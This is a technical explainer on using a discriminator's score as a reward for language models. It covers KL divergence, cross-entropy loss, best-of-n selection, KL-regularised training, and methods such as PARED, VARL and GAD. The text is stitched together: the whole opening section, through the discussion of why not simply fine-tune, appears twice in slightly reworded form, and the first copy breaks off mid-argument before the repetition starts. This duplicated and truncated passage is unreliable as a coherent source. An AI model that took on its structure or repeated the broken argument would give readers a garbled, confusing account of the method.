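# Using a discriminator's score as a reward for language models: best-of-n selection and KL-regularised training

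## What is a discriminator, and what does it mean to use its score as a reward?

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether an example came from real data or from a model built to imitate that data. For language models, the real data are demonstrations, which are responses by people or a stronger model that the model being trained should imitate. The discriminator takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score, the estimated probability that the response is a demonstration. A developer can use this score as a reward, meaning a numerical grade for the response, either to pick the best of several responses or to train the model to produce responses that score higher.

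The method became known for generating images after 2014, but its results on text in the following years were disappointing. It came back between 2024 and 2026 in a form that looks much like ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Policies, demonstrations and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software draws one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions is called a policy. Here, π is the policy and a whole response counts as one action.

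Demonstrations come from a distribution, μ(y|x), that nobody can write down, so developers have only samples from it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used 22,000 examples of people fixing buggy Python programs. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, collected answers from the commercial model GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 user instructions.

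The usual thing to do with demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to maximise the average of log π(y|x) over the demonstrated responses. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that this is the same, up to a constant, as minimising KL(μ‖π), the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

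KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it uses natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. If another policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1, its divergence from the reference is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. Swapping the two distributions changes the result to 0.51 nats. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If a policy gives zero probability to a response that occurs among the demonstrations, KL(μ‖π) is infinite, so SFT trains the model to keep some probability on every response in its training set.

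Reinforcement learning uses grades instead of examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that an expert can teach a robot or virtual character by rewarding or punishing what it does, or by showing it how to do the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses grades. People judge which of two responses is better, developers train a preference reward model to predict those judgments, and the language model is then trained to raise its average predicted grade. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from π_ref, the policy before reinforcement learning. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the penalised reward of a single response as R(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses,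 the penalty is β·KL(π‖π_ref). Human preferences are often slow and expensive to collect, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025), and a discriminator doesn't need them.

### How a discriminator learns

The training set consists of demonstrations, with the label 1, and the policy's own responses to the same kind of prompts, with the label 0. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy:

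L(D) = −E_{y∼μ}[log D(x,y)] − E_{y∼π}[log(1 − D(x,y))]

The first term is small when D is near 1 on demonstrations, the second when D is near 0 on policy outputs. A demonstration that gets D = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets D = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything pays 0.69 on each term, 1.39 in all. Any loss reliably below that, on responses held out from training, means the classifier has found some difference between the two groups. A second yardstick is the AUC, the chance that a random demonstration scores above a random policy output; 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart. (Some papers swap the labels. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss so that a low D marks the expert.)

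This loss does not measure quality. If the demonstrations are longer than the policy's responses, or use fewer bullet points, the discriminator can tell them apart by length or bullet points alone. Damani and colleagues list verbosity, word choice and formatting among the features a discriminator can exploit when its input is raw text. To address this, they use a feature map, a function φ that determines which properties of a response the discriminator receives. In their bug-fixing task, φ deletes the model's reasoning and leaves the repaired program. Wiliński and colleagues remove much more information, reducing each response to eight numbers: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length.

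The classifier can be large or tiny. Damani and colleagues add a classification layer to a copy of the language model, while Wiliński and colleagues need only a logistic regression on the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. In both cases the raw output is the logit, log(D/(1−D)), which a sigmoid function converts into the probability D. A D of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, 0.9 to about 2.2, and 0.99 to about 4.6. For an ideal discriminator, the logit is the logarithm of a density ratio, the response's probability under the demonstrations divided by its probability under the policy.

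### Two uses for the score

Write r(x,y) for the reward that a developer derives from D. It may be D itself, log D or the logit.

One way to use the reward is best-of-n selection, which leaves the model unchanged. The developer samples n responses y₁, …, yₙ from π(·|x), scores them all, and returns the one with the highest r(x,yᵢ). D, log D and the logit all select the same response, since each rises whenever the others do. Every prompt requires n generations for as long as the method is in use.

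The other use changes the weights. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

In the two-response example, let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with β = 1. The objective is 0.5 at the reference policy. Raising the probability of A to 0.9 gives 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53 after subtracting the KL penalty, which is slightly better. Always answering A gives 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is worse than not training. With β = 0.1, always answering A gives 0.93 and beats both other policies. A smaller β therefore means trusting the score more, which is hard to justify if the discriminator has learned to spot bullet points.

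Unlike selection from an unchanged model, training changes the policy whose old outputs the discriminator learned to recognise. A developer therefore has to decide whether to keep the discriminator frozen or refit it periodically on the policy's recent responses.

### Why not simply fine-tune?

SFT already uses the demonstrations, and it is simpler. Wiliński and colleagues object that it produces only a changed model, with no explicit objective that anyone could inspect, use to choose between responses, or optimise further. A developer can read the coefficients of a small discriminator to see, for instance, whether longer responses score higher. The discriminator's score can also rank the outputs of a model whose weights the developer does not change.

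The argument that carries the most weight, I think most readers of this literature would agree, concerns the model's own samples.

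## What is a discriminator, and what does it mean to use its score as a reward?

A discriminator is a classifier that estimates whether an example is real data or the output of a model built to imitate that data. In work on language models, the real data are demonstrations, which are responses that the model being trained should learn to imitate. They are written by people or by a stronger model. The discriminator takes a prompt and a response and outputs an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the response is a demonstration. A developer can use this number as a reward, which is a numerical grade for a response, either to pick the best of several responses or to train the model to produce responses that earn higher grades.

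The method became known for generating images after 2014, but its results on text in the following years were disappointing. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers returned to it in a form much like ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Policies, demonstrations and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far, and the software draws one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The model therefore defines a distribution π(y|x) over complete responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions is called a policy, and here a whole response counts as one action.

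Demonstrations have their own distribution, μ(y|x), which nobody can write down, so developers only have samples from it. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used 22,000 examples of people fixing buggy Python programs. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from a commercial model, GPT-5-Chat, to 200,000 user instructions.

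The usual thing to do with demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model's weights to maximise the average of log π(y|x) over the demonstrated responses. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, point out that this is the same, up to a constant, as minimising KL(μ‖π), the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the policy. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

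KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y)/Q(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. A policy that gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1 has a divergence from the reference of 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.51 nats. The divergence is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it has no upper bound. If a policy gives zero probability to a response that occurs among the demonstrations, KL(μ‖π) is infinite, so SFT pushes the model to keep some probability on every response in its training set.

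Reinforcement learning trains an agent on grades rather than examples. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) explains that an expert can teach a robot or virtual character by rewarding or punishing what it does, or by showing it how to do the task. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses grades. People judge which of two responses is better, and developers train a preference reward model to predict those judgments, then train the language model to raise its average predicted grade. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting from the policy the model had before reinforcement learning, π_ref. *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the penalised reward of a single response as R(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over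 the policy's own responses, the penalty is β·KL(π‖π_ref). *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes collecting human judgments as often slow and expensive. A discriminator doesn't need these judgments because it is trained on demonstrations.

### How a discriminator learns

The training set consists of demonstrations, with the label 1, and the policy's own responses, with the label 0. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy:

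L(D) = −E_{y∼μ}[log D(x,y)] − E_{y∼π}[log(1 − D(x,y))]

The first term is small when D is near 1 on demonstrations, the second when D is near 0 on policy outputs. A demonstration that gets D = 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that gets D = 0.1 adds 2.30, so confident mistakes dominate. A discriminator that outputs 0.5 for everything pays 0.69 on each term, 1.39 in all. Any loss reliably below that, on responses held out from training, means the classifier has found some difference between the two groups. A second yardstick is the AUC, the chance that a random demonstration scores above a random policy output; 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell them apart. (Some papers swap the labels. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the loss so that a low D marks the expert.)

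This loss has no term for quality, so if the demonstrations are longer than the policy's responses or use fewer bullet points, the discriminator can use that difference to tell them apart. Damani and colleagues list verbosity, word choice and formatting among the differences that a discriminator can pick up from raw text. Their remedy is a feature map, a function φ that determines which properties of a response the discriminator sees. In their bug-fixing task, φ deletes the model's reasoning and leaves the repaired program. Wiliński and colleagues remove much more, reducing each response to eight numbers: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, the proportions of five topics, and the length.

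The classifier can be large or small. Damani's group starts from a copy of the language model and adds a classification layer on top, while Wiliński's group uses logistic regression on the eight numbers, their squares and their pairwise products. In either case, the raw output, before a sigmoid function converts it to the probability D, is the logit, log(D/(1−D)). A D of 0.5 corresponds to a logit of 0, a D of 0.9 to about 2.2, and a D of 0.99 to about 4.6. For an ideal discriminator, the logit is the logarithm of a density ratio, which is the response's probability under the demonstrations divided by its probability under the policy.

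### Two uses for the score

Write r(x,y) for the reward that a developer derives from D. It may be D itself, log D or the logit.

One way to use the reward, best-of-n selection, leaves the model unchanged. The developer samples n responses from π(·|x), scores them all, and returns the one with the highest r(x,y). The result is the same whether the reward is D, log D or the logit, because all three rank responses in the same order. This requires generating n responses to every prompt for as long as the system is in use.

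The other use changes the weights. Training looks for the policy that maximises

E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

The two-response example shows how β balances reward against divergence from the reference policy. Let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, with β = 1. Staying at the reference policy yields 0.5. Raising the probability of A to 0.9 yields 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53. Always answering A yields 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, which is worse than not training at all. With β = 0.1, always answering A yields 0.93 and beats both of the other policies. The more a developer trusts the score, the smaller β can be. A discriminator that has only learned to detect bullet points deserves little trust, so it calls for a larger β.

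Training the policy also makes the discriminator outdated, because it learned to recognise outputs from an earlier version of the policy. A developer can keep the discriminator frozen anyway, or periodically refit it on the policy's recent responses.

### Why not simply fine-tune?

SFT already uses the demonstrations, and it is simpler. But Wiliński and colleagues object that it produces only a changed model, with no explicit objective that anyone could inspect, use to choose between responses, or optimise further. A developer can read the coefficients of a small discriminator and see, for instance, whether longer responses score higher. The discriminator's score can also rank a model's outputs without any change to the model's weights.

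A stronger argument for using a reward is that it grades what the model actually wrote, which avoids a mismatch between training and use. During SFT, the model predicts each token of a demonstration from the demonstration's earlier tokens. In use, it continues its own text, and one odd choice early on can lead it into text unlike anything in the training set. Language researchers call this exposure bias. Chi and colleagues need a discriminator to grade the weaker model's attempts against their stronger model, because the stronger model is a closed commercial one that returns text without probabilities.

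Reasoning models are another case, because many demonstrations contain an answer but not the reasoning that led to it. Cai and colleagues note that applying SFT properly would require summing the probability of the answer over every chain of reasoning that might precede it, which is infeasible in practice. A discriminator can score the final answer without considering the reasoning.

Using a discriminator's score as a reward adds no new information about what a good response is. The discriminator is trained on the same demonstrations as SFT, plus the policy's own outputs to compare them with. Whether this comparison justifies the added complexity is an empirical question, and the first results for text were unfavourable.

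### From images to text

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the discriminator in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator network turns random noise into an output such as an image, and a discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The discriminator is trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss given above, and the generator is trained to increase it. With unlimited capacity, the two networks reach equilibrium when the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly and D equals one half everywhere. They also warned that a generator trained too long against an outdated discriminator can collapse onto a few outputs.

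Two years later, *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to behaviour. The learner had recordings of an expert performing a physical control task in simulation, but no reward and no way to request more recordings. Copying the expert's moves directly tends to need a lot of data because small errors compound. The older alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a cost function that would make the expert's behaviour optimal, then trains a policy on it. Each step of the inference typically requires a full run of reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon proved that this two-step procedure amounts to matching how often the expert takes each action in each situation, and used a discriminator to do the matching directly.

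Text posed a problem that images did not. A generator of images learns by backpropagation through the discriminator: the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel gives the direction in which to nudge it. A slightly brighter pixel is still a pixel, but there is no word slightly further along from "cat". The derivative has nowhere to go once the software has drawn a discrete token. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round this by treating the generator as a policy and D as its reward. The tool is the policy gradient:

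∇E_{y∼π}[r(x,y)] = E_{y∼π}[r(x,y) · ∇log π(y|x)]

Training samples a response, scores it, and shifts the model's weights to make that response more likely in proportion to its score. Computing the right-hand side requires the derivative of the model's log-probabilities but nothing from inside the discriminator, though the resulting estimate is noisy. D could score only finished sentences, so Yu and colleagues valued each partial sentence by completing it several times and averaging the scores. They reported clear gains over maximum-likelihood training (the same objective as SFT) on synthetic data, poems, speeches and music.

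The gains did not hold up under better evaluation. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed that the field had mostly measured the quality of individual sentences and ignored diversity, so a model repeating one good sentence would have scored perfectly. Lowering any language model's temperature, a setting that concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, can raise quality while reducing diversity. On the synthetic test from the SeqGAN work, where lower is better, SeqGAN scored 8.74 and a maximum-likelihood model 9.40. At a temperature of 0.4, the maximum-likelihood model scored 5.50, better than every adversarial model in the comparison. When Caccia's group varied the temperature and plotted quality against diversity on real text, maximum likelihood beat the adversarial models they tested across the whole range, even though their own adversarial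 model had received six times as many tuning trials. They also found most official implementations prone to extreme mode collapse, and concluded that exposure bias, the original reason for trying adversarial training, did less harm than the difficulty of adversarial training on sequences. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap considerably, performing slightly better than maximum likelihood on one global measure but showing a sign of lower diversity on another.

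Recent methods start with a large pretrained model that already writes fluently before the discriminator is introduced. SeqGAN also began with a maximum-likelihood phase, but its generator was a small recurrent network. The starting point still matters, since Wulfmeier and colleagues could stabilise adversarial imitation on T5 models only from a checkpoint that maximum likelihood had already brought close to the data, and found it very hard to stabilise at all on PaLM2 models. Recent methods also add a KL penalty towards a fixed reference policy, which SeqGAN's objective lacked. It is reasonable to credit these two changes for the revival, but the new work also uses different tasks and optimisers, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

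Four methods make up most of the current family. PARED, by Wiliński and colleagues, fits a logistic discriminator to a few named features and uses log D for both best-of-n selection and KL-regularised training. VARL, by Damani and colleagues, multiplies D by the result of a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, so a wrong answer gets no reward however human it looks. GAD, by Chi and colleagues, trains a smaller model on a stronger one's text with a discriminator that keeps updating, and replaces cross-entropy with a loss on pairs of responses. RARO, by Cai and colleagues, uses one language model as both the policy and a critic. The critic compares an expert answer with the policy's and either picks out the expert's or calls a tie.

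## What does the score measure, and how is it turned into a reward?

PARED uses log D as its reward and VARL uses D itself. The choice does not affect best-of-n selection, but it affects training because the gap between two rewards determines how strongly an update favours one response over the other. The meaning of those gaps depends on what the discriminator has learned.

### The score of an ideal discriminator

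Consider a single prompt and a training set with equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs. A response y contributes the following to the cross-entropy loss:

−μ(y)·log D(y) − π(y)·log(1 − D(y))

An ideal discriminator has unlimited data and no restriction on its form, so it can set D(y) separately for every response. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to D(y) is zero, which happens when μ(y)/D(y) = π(y)/(1 − D(y)). Solving for D(y) gives

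D*(y) = μ(y) / (μ(y) + π(y))

and the logit of D* is log(μ(y)/π(y)), the logarithm of the density ratio.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two possible responses, A and B. The demonstrations are A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so μ = (0.8, 0.2). The policy's probabilities are the reverse, so if we treat it as the reference policy, π_ref = (0.2, 0.8). Among 100 demonstrations and 100 policy outputs, A occurs 100 times, and 80 of those are demonstrations. So D*(A) is 0.8 and its logit is log 4, about 1.39. For B, D* is 0.2 and the logit is −1.39.

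Damani and colleagues use equal numbers of demonstrations and policy outputs. With twice as many demonstrations, every logit would rise by log 2, but the differences between responses' logits would stay the same.

The density ratio measures how much more often the demonstrators give a response than the policy does, so a response can have a high ratio without being typical or good. If the demonstrators and the policy make the same mistake equally often, a response with that mistake has a ratio of 1 and a logit of 0, so the score doesn't penalise it. Rare responses can score high. Suppose a third response made up one in 1,000 demonstrations and one in 100,000 policy outputs. Its logit would be log 100, about 4.6, far above the 1.39 for A, even though A accounts for most of the demonstrations.

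### Training on pairs gives the same ratio

GAD trains its discriminator on pairs, each containing a demonstration y⁺ and a policy output y⁻ for the same prompt. The discriminator gives each response a score s, which can be any real number, and minimises the Bradley–Terry loss:

−log σ(s(x,y⁺) − s(x,y⁻))

Here σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the demonstration's score rises above the policy output's. (Preference reward models use the same loss on pairs that people have judged.)

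In the A and B example, a random pair consists of a demonstration of A and a policy output of B 64% of the time, and the reverse 4% of the time. The other 32% of pairs contain the same response twice, so they give no information about which response should score higher. The loss is lowest when the gap d = s(A) − s(B) satisfies σ(d) = 0.64/0.68, which makes d equal to log 16, about 2.77. The ordinary classifier's two logits, log 4 and −log 4 (about 1.39 and −1.39), differ by the same amount.

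Ma and colleagues prove the general result for a finite set of responses that all have positive probability under both distributions. The best unrestricted score is

s*(x,y) = log(μ(y|x)/π(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. It's there because the loss only involves differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of them changes nothing.

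The constant c(x) doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which compares responses to the same prompt. It also cancels out in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in all three papers, which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces each one according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. A pairwise score is harder to use outside such a group, because a score of zero doesn't mean that a response is equally likely to be a demonstration or a policy output, and a higher score on one prompt than on another may reflect only a difference in c(x).

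### The score depends on who supplied the negatives

The denominator of the density ratio comes from the negatives, the policy outputs in the discriminator's training set, so the same demonstrations can produce different rewards if the negatives change. Suppose the policy has overshot its target and now answers A 95% of the time. A new ideal discriminator would give A a logit of log(0.8/0.95), about −0.17, and B a logit of log(0.2/0.05), about 1.39. B now scores higher, although A is still four times as common among the demonstrations.

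This makes sense if the aim is to match the demonstrations, because the policy should go back to answering B a fifth of the time. It also means that the scores from a discriminator trained against one model's outputs don't generally apply to another model's. The reward that helped move the reference policy towards A would be wrong for this later policy.

Several methods deliberately mix their negatives. Ma and colleagues take half of each discriminator batch from recent versions of the policy, so that the reward depends less on what the latest version produces. If those earlier versions answered A and B equally often, the mixed negatives in the running example are (0.35, 0.65), and the gap between the scores of A and B shrinks from 2.77 to about 2.01. PARED gives half the weight to the initial training data and half to recent policy responses with their matching demonstrations. VARL uses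 only outputs that passed the verifier as negatives, half of them recent and half sampled at random from the whole run. In each case the ideal score compares μ with the mixture rather than with the current policy alone.

The score can also reflect who wrote the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues trained discriminators to separate demonstrations by GPT-5.1, prompted to write for adults or for children, from responses by a different model, GPT-OSS-20B. The pooled AUC on held-out responses was 0.875. When they instead compared GPT-5.1's responses under the demonstration prompts with its responses under a neutral prompt, the AUC was only 0.676. Much of what the first discriminators detected was probably a difference in how the two models write, rather than how well a response suited its audience. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier method, Sun and van der Schaar's *Inverse-RLignment*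 (2024), which is meant to reduce this problem by using the fine-tuned policy's outputs as positives and the initial policy's outputs as negatives.

### Four ways to turn the score into a reward

The table compares the common rewards. In the formulas, m is an equal mixture of the two distributions, (μ + π)/2. The last column gives the average reward over the policy's outputs when the discriminator is ideal.

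| Reward | Range | Sign | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average reward at D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| logit, log(D/(1−D)) | unbounded both ways | either | 1.39 | −1.39 | −KL(π‖μ) |
| −log(1−D) | 0 to ∞ | positive | 1.61 | 0.22 | log 2 − KL(π‖m) |
| log D | −∞ to 0 | negative | −0.22 | −1.61 | −log 2 − KL(π‖μ) + KL(π‖m) |
| D | 0 to 1 | positive | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1/2 − Δ(μ,π)/4 |

Damani and colleagues derive the rows for the logit, −log(1−D) and D. The first average contains the reverse KL divergence, so called because SFT minimises the KL divergence in the other direction. The second contains one of the two halves of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of KL(μ‖m) and KL(π‖m). The last contains the Vincze–Le Cam divergence:

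Δ(μ,π) = Σ (μ(y) − π(y))² / (μ(y) + π(y))

The row for log D follows from the first two, because log D equals the logit minus −log(1−D). *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) lists its divergence as unnamed. All four averages are highest when the policy matches the demonstrations exactly.

The rewards differ in which responses they separate most. Raising D from 0.9 to 0.99 adds about 2.3 to −log(1−D) but only 0.1 to log D. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 adds about 2.3 to log D but only 0.1 to −log(1−D). −log(1−D) therefore mostly separates responses that already look like demonstrations, while log D mostly separates those that obviously don't. The logit separates both kinds widely, rising by about 2.4 in each case, while D itself rises by only 0.09.

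How much the choice among the four rewards matters in training depends on the details of GRPO. Ma and colleagues subtract each group's average reward and then divide by the group's standard deviation. In a group containing only As and Bs, this makes the four rewards practically equivalent, because each gives A the higher score and the division removes the size of the gap. The choice then matters only when a group contains at least three different scores. Damani and colleagues leave out the division, so the size of the gap still matters in VARL.

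### What a policy update actually follows

The last column of the table only partly describes what each reward minimises. The averages in it assume that the discriminator adjusts whenever the policy changes, but a policy update holds D fixed, even if the developer refits it before the next update.

Let g(D) be the reward, and suppose an update slightly raises the probability of a response y. With D fixed, the average reward changes at the rate g(D(y)). If the ideal discriminator adjusted at the same time, D*(y) would fall a little, because y would have become more common among the policy's outputs. The rate would then be

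g(D) − D(1−D)·g′(D)

where g′ is the slope of the reward. The first rate is the one that training uses, and the second is the true derivative of the average in the table.

The two agree when the reward is the logit. The logit's slope is 1/(D(1−D)), so the second term is 1 for every response. Subtracting the same number from every response's reward doesn't change the update, because raising one probability means lowering others by the same total. A policy update with the logit as its reward therefore follows the exact gradient of the reverse KL divergence.

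When the reward is D, it does not match the true derivative of the average reward. The slope of D is 1, so the true derivative is D − D(1−D), which equals D². For three responses with D values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the middle response is exactly average under the reward D, so GRPO pushes it neither up nor down. Under D², the values are 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, with an average of about 0.36, so the middle response would be pushed down. The updates with reward D follow the gradient of KL(μ‖m), whose derivative with respect to π(y) is −D*(y). Damani and colleagues say that using D corresponds to minimising the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which describes the average reward at the ideal discriminator but not the gradient that the updates follow.

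The reward −log(1−D) gives the exact gradient, up to a factor of two, of the full Jensen–Shannon divergence, but not of the half-divergence in the table, whose derivative is −log(1−D) − D. This is because the discriminator's lowest possible loss equals 2·log 2 minus twice the full divergence. At this minimum, a small change in D has no first-order effect on the loss, so only the direct effect of changing the policy remains, and that effect is −log(1−D). Chirra and colleagues match the logit and −log(1−D) to the same divergences with a different argument.

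The same kind of calculation for log D gives 2·KL(m‖μ). This divergence is infinite if the policy produces something that never occurs among the demonstrations, which is consistent with log D having no lower limit. KL(μ‖m), the divergence obtained from the reward D, is at most log 2.

These distinctions may not matter much in practice, because each of these gradients assumes an ideal discriminator that is refitted after every small step.

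Real discriminators fall short of this ideal, sometimes by design. Damani and colleagues skip the discriminator's update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is 80% or higher, to stop it from getting too far ahead of the policy. If the developer never refits the discriminator, repeated updates to the policy push it towards whatever scores highest, restrained only by the KL penalty, and don't minimise any of these divergences.

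### Reasons for choosing one reward over another

VARL gives wrong answers a reward of zero, so a correct answer with a negative reward would earn less than a wrong one. If the logit were the reward, a correct answer with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39. With log D, every correct answer would earn less than every wrong one. Damani and colleagues therefore require a reward whose average can't be negative. They also want it bounded, because a few enormous rewards can make the estimated gradient very noisy. Of the four functions they analyse (the fourth is the square root of D/(1−D)), only D meets both conditions. They argue this from the formulas and didn't test the other functions, since they used D in all their experiments.

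PARED has no verifier, so a negative reward does no such harm. Its reward, log D, comes from the original work on generating images. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises the generator's poor images, so D is close to zero. The slope of log(1−D) with respect to the logit is −D, so the generator receives almost no gradient. The slope of log D is 1−D, which is then close to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore recommended that the generator maximise log D instead of minimising log(1−D).

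Wiliński and colleagues caution that this argument doesn't establish stronger gradients or more stable training for their method. Policy gradients don't differentiate through the discriminator, so they don't use the slope that made log D attractive for images. Log D may still have some advantage because it separates poor responses more widely. For two responses with D values of 0.01 and 0.02, log D differs by 0.69 and −log(1−D) by only 0.01. But dividing by the group's standard deviation would largely remove that advantage, and a larger gap can also amplify the discriminator's mistakes.

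Experiments that compare these rewards directly come mostly from games and simulated robots. Chirra and colleagues searched for a better reward by having a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, write new functions of the logit by combining earlier ones. They trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a simplified version of the game Space Invaders, and kept the functions whose policies behaved most like the expert. The winner, with ℓ for the logit, was

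r(ℓ) = 0.5 · σ(ℓ) · (tanh(ℓ) + 1)

Like D, the reward found by the search stays between 0 and 1, but it falls towards zero faster for poor behaviour. It gives A about 0.75 and B about 0.01. In the game used for the search, it raised normalised returns by 12.5% over −log(1−D), the best of the existing rewards. It also did better on two other simplified Atari games and on most measures in simulated robot control, though the logit had a slightly higher median there.

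One of their follow-up tests is relevant to VARL's choice. They compared the new function with its two components, one of which is D itself, σ(ℓ). On Space Invaders, D did worst of the three. They attribute this to the reward D gives nearly random behaviour, which they associate with logits around −1.8. At −1.8, D is still 0.14, while the new function is below 0.01.

It's hard to say how far this applies to language models, which they didn't test. In their games, a policy collects a reward at every step, so mostly negative rewards can teach it to end the game early. They suggest this is probably why the logit and log D did poorly. A language model that receives one reward for a whole response has no such incentive, since a constant added to every reward cancels within the group. The finding that D gives too much reward for poor behaviour seems more likely to apply to language models, but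 someone would need to test it on text. The new function doesn't correspond to any valid divergence in this family, so it lacks the theoretical guarantee that the others have with an ideal discriminator.

### What a small discriminator can see

Unlike the discriminators described so far, PARED's can't give every response its own score, because it receives only eight numbers in place of the text. Two are ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, from 1 to 10, given by a fixed model, Gemma 3 27B. Five are topic proportions from a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. The last is the response's length in tokens divided by 2,048. Wiliński and colleagues fit the topic model only once, on the initial policy's responses and the matching demonstrations, so refitting the discriminator changes only the weights on the eight numbers.

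With such a feature map, the density ratio in the ideal score becomes q_μ(z)/q_π(z), where q_μ and q_π are the distributions of the feature values z in the demonstrations and the policy's responses. All responses with the same features therefore get the same score. If two answers have the same ratings, topics and length, but one contains an error that Gemma missed, the discriminator can't score the other higher. Their shared ratio is the average of the full-text density ratios of all responses with those features, weighted by how often the policy produces each response.

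A second limitation of PARED's classifier is that its logit can only be a weighted sum of 44 numbers (the features, their squares and their 28 pairwise products) plus a constant. The squares let it favour a moderate length over a very short or very long one. The products let the effect of one feature depend on another, so extra length can count for more in a harmless response than in a harmful one. Each audience has its own discriminator, so the same feature can count differently for adults and children.

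Wiliński and colleagues work out exactly what this classifier can detect. Let u be the list of 44 numbers, and start with all weights at zero, so that D is 0.5 for every response. The gradient of the classifier's objective with respect to the weights is then

½ · (E_μ[u] − E_π[u])

If the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same average for each of the 44 numbers, this gradient is zero. Logistic regression has no separate local optima, so a zero gradient means that no other weights would do better. The discriminator therefore outputs 0.5 for every input, even if the two sets differ in other ways.

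Those differences can be large. Suppose half of a policy's responses are 400 tokens long and half are 600. Among the demonstrations, one in eight is 300 tokens long, six in eight are 500, and one in eight is 700. Both groups have a mean length of 500 tokens and the same variance, so the averages of length and squared length match. If the other features have the same distribution in both groups and are unrelated to length, the averages of all the products match too. PARED's discriminator would then do no better than chance, even though a person could tell the groups apart every time by length alone.

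## What happens when the score picks the best of n samples?

Best-of-n selection returns the highest-scoring of n samples. It is less sensitive than training to how the discriminator's score D is converted into a reward, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Any reward that rises with D leads to the same choice of response.

This means D doesn't have to be calibrated. (With a calibrated discriminator, 80% of the responses that get a D of 0.8 are demonstrations.) In the running example, the demonstrators answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the reference policy does the reverse. If an overconfident discriminator doubles every logit, D(A) rises from 0.8 to 0.94 and D(B) falls from 0.2 to 0.06, but best-of-n still picks A whenever it is among the samples.

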